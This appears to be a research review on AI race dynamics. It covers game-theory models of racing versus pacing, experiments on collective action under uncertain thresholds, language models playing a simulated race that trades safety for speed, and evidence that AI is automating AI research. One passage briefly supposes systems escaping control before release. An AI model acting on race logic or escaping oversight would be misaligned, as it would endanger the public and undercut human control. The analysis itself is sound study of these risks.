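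In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm chooses any speed from 0 to 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the gap widens. The paper uses "pacing" more narrowly than most discussions of AI do, to mean that both firms advance along the threshold at rate g, where there is no danger.

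Because the hazard can rise during a race, the paper summarises it as an effective hazard h, the constant hazard that would make an endless race from the threshold worth the same to the firms. If both firms race forever, each earns 1/(r − (α − β) + h) times its current profit. If both pace forever, each earns 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current profit. Racing is worth more when h is below the lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β).

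The leader gains by slowing, even against a rival that always races, when h is above the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α. This cutoff comes from comparing the value of a race with the value of slowing while the rival races to catch up. During the catch-up, the leader's profit changes at rate gα − β and the leader faces no danger.

In the low-risk range, below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and firms that are level on the threshold never pace forever. In the middle range, between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. In the high-risk range, above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in all circumstances is not. As in Conitzer's game, both firms are better off racing when the risk is low, so there is no coordination failure for transparency to fix. But the firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that they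 would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to society.

The paper illustrates the middle range with α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.0, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A leader on the safety threshold is 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it slows to half speed while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays flat until then, because its own progress raises that profit at a rate of 1 and its rival's progress lowers it at the same rate.

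The profit earned during the slowdown is worth 0.150, and discounting reduces everything that follows to about 55% of its value. If both firms race after the rival has caught up, the leader's future is worth 0.345 before discounting and 0.189 after, for a total of 0.340. This is less than the 0.345 from racing from the start, because the leader gives up its lead for only a brief period of safety. If both firms pace after the rival catches up, the future is worth 0.4 before discounting, and the total rises to 0.370.

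The same calculation at other levels of danger shows how the cutoffs work.

| Effective hazard | Race at once | Slow, then both race | Slow, then both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 | Pacing |

At 0.9, with these payoffs, the leader should slow only if it thinks the rival is at least about 17% likely to pace after catching up. Watching the rival during the slowdown would not help the leader judge that probability, because a rival that intends to pace will race until it catches up, just like a rival that will never slow.

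A lead also makes slowing less attractive. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, two firms that are level can sustain pacing once the hazard reaches 0.5. A firm that is 0.1 ahead would slow to let its rival catch up only if the hazard were above about 0.70.

If firms wait too long to pause, they can lose the incentive to do so. Two equally advanced firms above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and they face danger and lose growth while they wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9, they prefer to pause only if they are within about 0.06 of the threshold. Racing past it for 0.12 units of time, about a ninth of the average time before disaster, would use up that margin. Firms further above the threshold would rather keep racing, even though they know the danger and trust each other.

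Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour pacing, but safety work alone may not end the race. In the paper's example with a hazard that rises steadily above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

### How long a detection lag pacing can survive

In the model just described, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a fixed lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. Each firm sees only its rival's deployed models, so either can race in secret for a period of L and build a lead of (1 − g)L before the other notices. The rival can respond by racing, but the cheating firm keeps its lead.

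The effect of the lag depends on the hazard.

- **Low hazard:** if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), no lag is short enough to sustain joint pacing, because both firms prefer to race.
- **Middle hazard:** if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β) and the hazard never reaches (1 − g)α, joint pacing is possible up to a maximum lag. Each firm paces because it expects its rival to race once it discovers any cheating.
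- **High hazard:** if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, joint pacing is possible at any lag. Each firm does best to pace if the other paces, without any threat of punishment.

If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the paper's formula gives the maximum lag for the same α, β, g and r. At a hazard of 0.6, the maximum is about 0.09 units of time, or a twentieth of the average time before disaster in a race. At 0.9, it is about 0.61 units, or just over half of that time. Less dangerous technology therefore needs much faster detection. These lags can't be converted to months from the model alone.

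A short lag makes pacing possible, but joint racing is still an equilibrium at every positive lag, so firms could race even with excellent monitoring. The paper suggests that outside evaluators who track internal progress could shorten the lag.

The lag makes a slowdown hard to start in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm is slow to learn that its rival has joined, and hard to sustain in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where a firm is slow to learn that its rival has abandoned the slowdown. Faster detection never hurts in the second model, but that may be because the model includes no rival that refuses to stop. It also assumes that AI systems create no danger until a firm deploys them. If a system could speed up AI research or escape control before release, secret racing would be dangerous as well as profitable, and the model would understate the harm from a long lag.

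### When information about rivals raises the danger

An older model appears to contradict these results. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which chooses once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. In the model, the danger increases as teams learn more about each other, a result that surprised its authors. More teams and greater enmity between them also raise the danger.

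In this model, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes three information conditions for the model, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

A two-team example shows why information can do harm. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each team considers losing as bad as disaster. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. At that level, cutting safety slightly would raise a team's chance of winning by just enough to offset the added risk.

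If both capabilities are public, the weaker team drops all its precautions because it would otherwise lose. The stronger team can set its safety level equal to its lead and still win. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. In a quarter of cases, the lead is above 0.5 and publicity makes the race safer. In the rest, the leader learns that the race is close and cuts its safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also study how incomplete information about capabilities affects investment in safety when rivals are unequal. The two-team case suggests that the effect depends on whether disclosure reveals a wide gap or a narrow one.

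The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues assumes that both states know the size of the gap between them, the value of the prize and the harm from losing control. The model has four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, the range between those two, either a joint race or a joint pause is stable. In Subversion, the state in front pauses and the one behind races.

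Subversion can arise when one state has a clear lead. Suppose losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the winner takes everything, and the leading state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leading state does best by pausing, whatever its rival does. The trailing state does best by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. More information would not help, because each state already knows all of this.

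The speed-changing model of Fudenberg and Koh also has a leader that slows while a follower races, but the game continues, so the follower can pace once it has caught up. In the four-world model, the choice is final, so the follower keeps its improved chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues do not model uncertainty about the gap but, following Armstrong and colleagues, conjecture that greater uncertainty would make a joint pause stable in more cases.

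| Model | What both sides know | What a side may not know | Can a side react? | Effect of revealing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Hazard and profits | Whether the rival has stopped, and whether it ever would | Yes, by stopping | Helps rational rivals that trust each other, but can hurt when trust is limited |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Hazard, profits and the speed of safety progress | The rival's undeployed progress | Yes, by changing speed | Allows pacing at more levels of danger |
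| Armstrong and colleagues | How safety reduces speed | Its own capability, its rivals', or both | No | Raises the danger on average |
| Roussel and colleagues | The gap, the prize and the cost of disaster | The rival's choice | No | Not modelled |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the players see. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams see one another's capability, so they know how close the race is. A firm in *Racing to Ruin* learns that it can stop safely when it sees another firm stop.

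Timing also matters. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* still finds that revealing capability helps, in a model where firms see it continuously and can respond. A single observation shows a rival's position, while repeated observations also show whether it is slowing down. A one-off report that two developers are level could therefore make both more reckless, whereas a continuous record of their progress could let them slow down together. These models do not guarantee that the second effect would outweigh the first.

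### If developers disagree about the danger

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that the firms agree on the hazard, but real developers may not. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more, so roughly half or more put it lower. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise, so rivals are likely to judge the balance of power differently too.

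*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* does not model disagreement, but its payoffs can be used to infer how disagreement could lead both sides to race. Suppose the leader in the earlier example believes the effective hazard is 0.9 and its rival believes it is 0.3. The rival expects 0.435 from racing and 0.4 from joint pacing, so it races, and would do so even if it were certain that the leader would pace. The leader knows this and races too, because it expects 0.345 from racing and 0.340 from slowing alone.

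A single sceptic is therefore enough to start a race, even if the leader is right about the danger. Monitoring the sceptic would only confirm that it is racing. No news about the leader would change the sceptic's decision, so its strategic uncertainty is not binding. Its fundamental uncertainty may be, because evidence that the hazard is 0.9 could persuade it to pace. The problem looks strategic to the leader, but it comes from the sceptic's beliefs about the hazard.

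If the leader believed instead that the hazard was 1.2, it would slow down while its lead lasted. The sceptic would then overtake it and take the frontier past the safety threshold. The leader would have delayed the danger by only the 0.2 units of time the sceptic needed to catch up.

Doubt about a rival's beliefs can be as harmful as open disagreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that thinks the hazard is low behaves much like Fudenberg and Koh's stubborn type, which never stops, so part of the trust in the model can be read as confidence that the rival sees the same danger. Published evidence about the danger could raise that confidence and move two firms from the low-trust zone to a higher one, even if it revealed nothing about either firm's conduct. The comparison is imperfect because the stubborn type, unlike a sceptic, cannot change its mind.

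Both models fix the top speed, so progress cannot become self-accelerating, but the payoff formulas show what a higher top speed would do. Suppose AI's contribution to research doubled the top speed from 1 to 2 while safety work continued at the old rate of 1/2. The cutoffs would rise from 0.5 and 1.0 to 1.5 and 3.0. If the hazard stayed at 0.9, the firms would move from the middle range to the low-risk range, because racing would bring more profit for the same danger per unit of time. In that case, proof that AI was accelerating research would give the firms a reason to race.

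If the hazard rises as capability gets further ahead of safety, faster progress also increases the hazard. In the paper's example, where the hazard rises steadily, doubling the top speed raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 2.1, which is still in the middle range. The effect of acceleration therefore depends on how quickly the hazard rises as the gap between capability and safety grows.

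## Laboratory experiments on uncertain risks and uncertain partners

The firms in these models calculate without error. Experimenters can test whether people behave the same way by paying volunteers to play similar games, and can vary what the players know about the danger while keeping everything else the same.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The clearest test comes from *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), which put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten to play a game about climate change, though the players did not know that was its subject. Each player lost €15 unless the group contributed enough poker chips. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. Before contributing, players proposed a group target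 and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding.

With full certainty, the group needed 150 chips, or 15 from each player. In the other treatments, a wheel spun after players contributed determined the size of the loss (between €10 and €20), the number of chips needed (between 100 and 200), or both.

| What the players did not know | Groups sure of averting the loss | Average group contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
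|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 chips | 98% |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 chips | 98% |
| Chips needed | 0 of 10 | 77 chips | 18% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 chips | 25% |

The two groups that failed under certainty each had one member who gave far less than pledged. When the number of chips needed was uncertain, only four of the 20 groups reduced the chance of disaster at all, to between 80% and 93%, and all four then lost when the wheel was spun.

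The explanation is the value of one more chip to the player who buys it. Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine players give 15 each. A player who gives 14 saves €1 but loses €15, so everyone giving 15 is an equilibrium. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because no one player can supply 150 chips, but all the players prefer the equilibrium in which the group succeeds. They only have to coordinate on it, and talking is enough for that.

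If the group instead needs somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer, and pays her another €0.05. She gets €0.20 for a chip that costs €1, while the group as a whole gets €2. All ten players would therefore gain if everyone bought all 20 of their chips, but each does better by not buying the expensive ones. If no one buys those, the group has at most 100 chips, so the cheap chips no longer reduce the risk either and buying none becomes the best choice. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect, because the chip that completes the 150 still averts an average loss of €15.

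The calculation also predicts how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate. If the possible thresholds span R chips, one more chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds its €1 price only when R is below about 15.8. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this with ten groups of ten people for each of five values of R.

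| Chips needed | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups sure of averting the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 treatment, the six groups that did not reach full safety still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match those in the 2012 paper, so the two papers probably share those groups and provide less evidence than two separate experiments would.

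Uncertainty about where the disaster would begin undermined cooperation by changing what players expected of one another, but uncertainty about how bad it would be did not. When the threshold was known, nearly everybody kept a promise that nothing enforced, because breaking it would have hurt the person who broke it. For AI, this suggests that good enough progress transparency could partly substitute for rival transparency. That standard would be hard to meet, since even narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 did not help a single group avoid the disaster.

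### News that arrives halfway

Those students decided only once and learned nothing new during the game. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, spread the game over ten rounds, so that players could see whether others were keeping their pledges. The 240 participants, from the University of Western Australia campus, played in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could give $0, $2 or $4 per round. If the group's contributions fell short of a threshold, each player lost 90% of their remaining money. The threshold was $120 in one treatment and anywhere between $0 and $240 in the other three. Before round 6, some groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed.

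Nine of ten groups with a known threshold gave at least $120 in total. When the threshold was uncertain, three of ten groups did so with no warning, four of ten after a warning that narrowed the range to $84 to $156, and seven of ten after one that narrowed it to $108 to $132. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with so few groups, the gap between seven successes and three could be due to chance.

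The groups without news gave $101 on average, far more than the total of about $11 predicted for self-interested players and close to the total of about $107 that was best for the group as a whole. Even that best total left a 56% chance of disaster, because guaranteed safety would have cost all $240 the group had. Some collective risk-taking therefore reflects the price of safety and would persist among players who trusted each other completely.

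Hurlstone, White and Newell varied the threshold, the total a group had to contribute, in a larger online experiment with 750 people in groups of five, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. When the threshold was known to be 100 tokens, half of what a group owned, all 25 groups reached it. When groups knew only that it lay between 50 and 150, 80% of them reached 100 and average contributions did not clearly fall, so the usual effect of uncertainty was weak. When the threshold was known to be 150 tokens, three quarters of what a group owned, only 64% of groups reached it. Another 25 groups knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, and 28% of them reached 150.

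More than a third of the groups failed to avoid the danger once doing so became expensive, even though they were certain about it. Developers may likewise manage a short delay to a training run but not a long stop, even with the same evidence of danger in both cases.

Bad news also came too late to help much. Some groups knew at first only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned before round 6 that it was close to 150. They gave far more in the second half, but only 28% reached 150 after a moderately precise warning and 36% after a very precise one. The rules let a group give at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so a group that had given 50 by then needed the maximum from every player in every round. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model face a similar problem when they race too far past the safety threshold to want to pause. An interim target might help, since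 Hurlstone and colleagues cite an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which a target halfway through the game modestly raised the chance of reaching the final one.

In both of their experiments, players renewed their proposals and pledges before round 6. In the online experiment, the renewed figures predicted what groups eventually gave, but the opening figures generally did not. A developer's promise to slow down may be a poor guide to what it will do if the promise was made before the latest evidence.

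### Private signals and absent players

Everyone in the threshold games had the same information, but rival developers hold different evidence, as in Morris and Shin's theory of private signals. *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (Ioannou and Makris, 2019) reviews three experiments that test this theory.

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) had participants decide repeatedly whether to attack a currency, which pays only if enough others attack too. The possible profit changed each time. In some sessions everyone saw it, and in others each participant saw only a private, slightly inaccurate signal of it. In both kinds of session, participants attacked once the value they saw passed a cut-off. With private signals, the cut-offs were close to the theory's prediction. With public information, participants took the joint risk somewhat more readily, and their behaviour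 lay between that prediction and the equilibrium that pays the group most.

This supports the claim that public news about the danger could make joint slowing easier than equally good private news. But Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007), with two players and five possible states of the world, found no clear difference between public and private information in short-term play. Behaviour under private information moved towards the theoretical prediction only over a long series of games, and developers deciding on a major slowdown will not get dozens of practice rounds. Szkup and Trevino (2015) let participants pay for more precise private signals and found, contrary to their theory, that those with better information coordinated on attacking more often.

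*Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (2009), by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, proposed a way to measure how much doubt about other people lowers the value of a risky choice. Participants chose between a sure payment and a risky option that paid only if enough others also chose it. The sure payment at which a participant switches is her certainty equivalent, the amount she values as much as the gamble on other people. Comparing it with her choices between sure payments and ordinary lotteries separates doubt about people from dislike of chance. For example, a participant who is indifferent to ordinary risk and values a possible €10 from the risky option the same as a certain €6 behaves as if she thought there was a 60% chance that enough others would choose it. Although the games had several equilibria, aggregate behaviour was fairly predictable.

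The most direct comparison of the two uncertainties is Ioannou and Makris's online experiment with 220 students at the University of Southampton. Each student had £12 and could pay a fee of £9 or £10 to register for a prize of £12.50. The prize was paid only if at least 16 students registered when the fee was £9, or at least 15 when it was £10. In the baseline, everyone knew the prize and that there were 17 players. In the treatment with uncertain fundamentals, each student had a private hint about the value that set both the prize and the number of registrations required. The hint could be wrong by up to £2.50 in terms of the prize. In the other treatment, the number of players was random, with an average of 17.

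| What the students did not know | Registered, fee £9 | Registered, fee £10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the game | 47% | 53% |
| Exact prize and number required | 44% | 47% |
| Number of players | 5% | 5% |

Private hints about the prize made no detectable difference to registration, while uncertainty about the number of players reduced it almost to zero. Ioannou and Makris found the same gap between the baseline and the treatment with an uncertain number of players when they repeated both with about four players and with about 19.

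Ordinary strategic uncertainty was costly in the baseline. With a £9 fee, registering was worthwhile only for a student who saw at least a 72% chance that 15 or more of the other 16 would register. About half the students registered, but no group reached the required number, so they all lost their fee. Average earnings were £7.24 in the baseline and £11.55 when the number of players was uncertain, because almost nobody in the latter case paid the fee for a project that was going to fail. A partial slowdown can likewise leave those who join it worse off than no slowdown.

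The size of the contrast is partly due to the design. With an average of 17 players, there was about a 28% chance that too few were present to meet a requirement of 16. Even if everyone registered, the expected prize was therefore £8.99, a penny less than the fee, so uncertainty about the number of players removed the reason to cooperate. With an intermediate hint about the prize, a student would still have gained £3.50 on average if everyone registered, which made that outcome almost as attractive as it was without uncertainty about the prize.

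Barrett and Dannenberg's results fit the same pattern. Uncertainty about the size of a loss and small errors in players' private information about a prize both concern the facts, and neither changed behaviour much. Uncertainty about a threshold also concerns the facts, but it destroyed cooperation because it removed each player's reason to contribute. Whether an uncertainty is fundamental or strategic seems to matter less than whether it changes what a cautious, self-interested player gains by joining in. The closest counterpart in AI to an unknown number of players is a secret project. A government might trust every developer it knows of and still refuse to slow development if it thought there might be another.

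### Two players in the role of AI companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a game that more closely resembles a race between developers. In each round, two players choose between Safe development, which moves them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins the prize, and tied players split it. The winner may then suffer a setback, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

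*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact payoffs. The prize is 100. In each round, a player who chooses Unsafe also earns 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2.0 against an Unsafe one, while a player who chooses Safe earns 1.0 and 0.6, respectively. A setback wipes out everything the winner has earned. The loser keeps its earnings from the rounds and faces no setback, however often it chose Unsafe. The next table shows the expected payoffs when each player sticks to one choice throughout.

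| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a 10% risk, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and both players do slightly better if both choose it. At 60% and 90%, each player does best to match the other, as in the middle range of the worked game. Raising the risk from 60% to 90% thus greatly reduces the payoff from choosing Unsafe but keeps players in that range.

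Before collecting their data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% risk than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also predicted that people who disliked risk in a separate test would play more safely, and this prediction failed too. Unsafe play was common at every level of risk, and Pham and colleagues calculate from the same data that people chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. The gap between the 10% treatment and the other two was larger, but it was not statistically significant after the first round.

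The players responded more clearly to each other. In a level race, the estimated odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would choose Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead, though this result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis, not significant in another, and disappeared among players who had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

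The payoffs give players a reason to watch their rivals so closely, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race at the 90% level, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who is always Safe runs a 10% risk of a setback but has an expected payoff of about 99, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Joint safety therefore breaks down easily, even when choosing Unsafe every round would be ruinous. Real developers may face the same temptation to take one risk at a time.

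Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation, not only address individual risk. Their experiment supports the view that rivals' observed conduct matters, but it cannot show which remedy would work better, because only the risk varied and every pair competed under the same rules. They also looked for the effects of the rival's moves only after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm those effects. In addition, a setback in the experiment harms only the careless winner, whereas the disaster in the worked game ruins both developers.

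### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe in 22% of rounds and Claude Opus 5 in 33%. The models also differed in whether they responded to risk, as the results for five of them show.

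| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Each figure comes from only ten races. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it hardly reacted to its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what human players did.

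It isn't clear how far any of these choices reflect an understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. The models that played may have understood the game better or worse. Instructions affected the models' play far more than any measured trait affected people's. People's taste for risk had almost no relation to Unsafe play. When models received a description of their company's executive, changing it from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

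Pham and colleagues also extended the race to three, four and five companies, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of decisions, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. When given no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano took more risks in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%), like people in the two-player game. But each added company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of more competitors. The results are better evidence of how the models respond to a written game than of how companies would behave.

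### From students to developers and governments

In the formula behind the threshold experiments, the range of uncertainty a group can tolerate depends on the size of the loss relative to the cost of contributing. The students stood to lose €15. If they had stood to lose €150 and the chips had cost the same, a group could have tolerated a range of about 158 chips instead of 15.8, and even the widest range in the experiments would have left each player a reason to contribute. A government that fears catastrophe is in a very different position from a student, but the formula suggests that if it counts the full harm, it might cooperate despite much vaguer evidence than the students had. A company that counts only its own lost profits has a smaller loss to weigh against an expensive delay, and may need far more precise evidence.

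Students also know the odds, because they all see on a screen that every threshold between the same two numbers is equally likely. No institute can give developers such a range for the level of capability at which self-accelerating progress becomes dangerous, and developers disagree about whether that level exists. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which cooperation also suffered when players did not know the odds of each threshold. But those players still knew that there was a threshold, unlike a developer who doubts that the danger exists.

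Most of these players also start out equal. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe, the software made half of each group of six poor by forcing them to give the maximum for three rounds while the other three gave nothing. Players then chose how much to give. Without communication, the rich kept giving much less than the poor. When players could announce pledges, far more groups avoided disaster, because the rich signalled that they would make up for the poor players' smaller means and the poor believed them.

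That remedy works because contributions add up, so one player can give more to cover another's shortfall. Restraint in AI may not add up this way. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends on the most advanced system, so a leader's restraint cannot make up for a follower that keeps developing.

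## Measurements of whether AI progress is speeding itself up

Developers and governments have to estimate whether AI progress is speeding itself up, and a few companies hold most of the evidence. Those companies published more of it during 2026, and in November outside researchers reported on internal data from one of them, Anthropic.

The evidence concerns how much of the research AI does, how much faster progress is as a result, and whether that speedup is enough to keep progress accelerating. A strong result on one doesn't guarantee a strong result on the next. If AI did 26% of a project instantly, while the other 74% took as long as before, the project would run only 1.35 times as fast. A laboratory that AI had made twice as fast might also stay at that speed.

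### When a speed-up sustains itself

In a July research note, METR (2026), a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates frontier AI systems, described a third sense of "recursive self-improvement" besides the loose and strict ones: feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a test in which each system in a sequence must help build a successor that can make the next improvement with less work, or a larger improvement with the same resources. A rising curve alone does not pass this test, because progress can speed up in calendar time when more people work in parallel and share their methods, even as each improvement gets harder.

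Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, chose a definition that lends itself to measurement. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI capabilities keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, such as human staff and computing power. Their model follows a loop with three links:

1. Better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same computing power.
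2. More capable AI adds to the total research effort.
3. More research effort finds better algorithms.

Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities, and acceleration is self-sustaining if that product is above 1.

Suppose the feedback loop has a strength of 0.5, and an outside discovery makes algorithms 1% more efficient. Better AI then brings a further gain of 0.5%, which brings another of 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. The loop doubles the effect of every outside improvement. Ignoring growth in the computing power used for training, a laboratory whose other inputs grew steadily would eventually progress twice as fast as it would without the loop, but it would not keep accelerating. Even a clear doubling of the pace could therefore come from a loop only half as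 strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires.

### What developers report about AI's share of research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index provides the most direct figure on AI's share of AI research and development. The company introduced it in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its work from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and no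 measured area had reached AL5.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the industry has no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky. The index also does not measure how much time AI saved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026. The engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on them. Work of this kind raises AI's share of research without speeding up the rest of the research by nearly as much.

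Anthropic also reports an eightfold rise in its engineers' code output, which it says almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the rise still implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided each line is as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

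Outsiders have reason to distrust such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case about automated research in its February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from people about their own productivity. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially well before automating it fully.

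Tests on fixed tasks don't depend on people's impressions. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, teams of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

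Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models for a better next step. A Claude model that could see how each session had turned out judged the choices. It preferred the AI's choice over the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the best evidence for acceleration. The results show improvement between models, but they cannot show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when the human had chosen badly.

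OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding inference (running models to write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research. OpenAI did not publish the starting share, so the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. In *Research acceleration*, a September post, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Neither statement shows how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

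### How much faster progress has become

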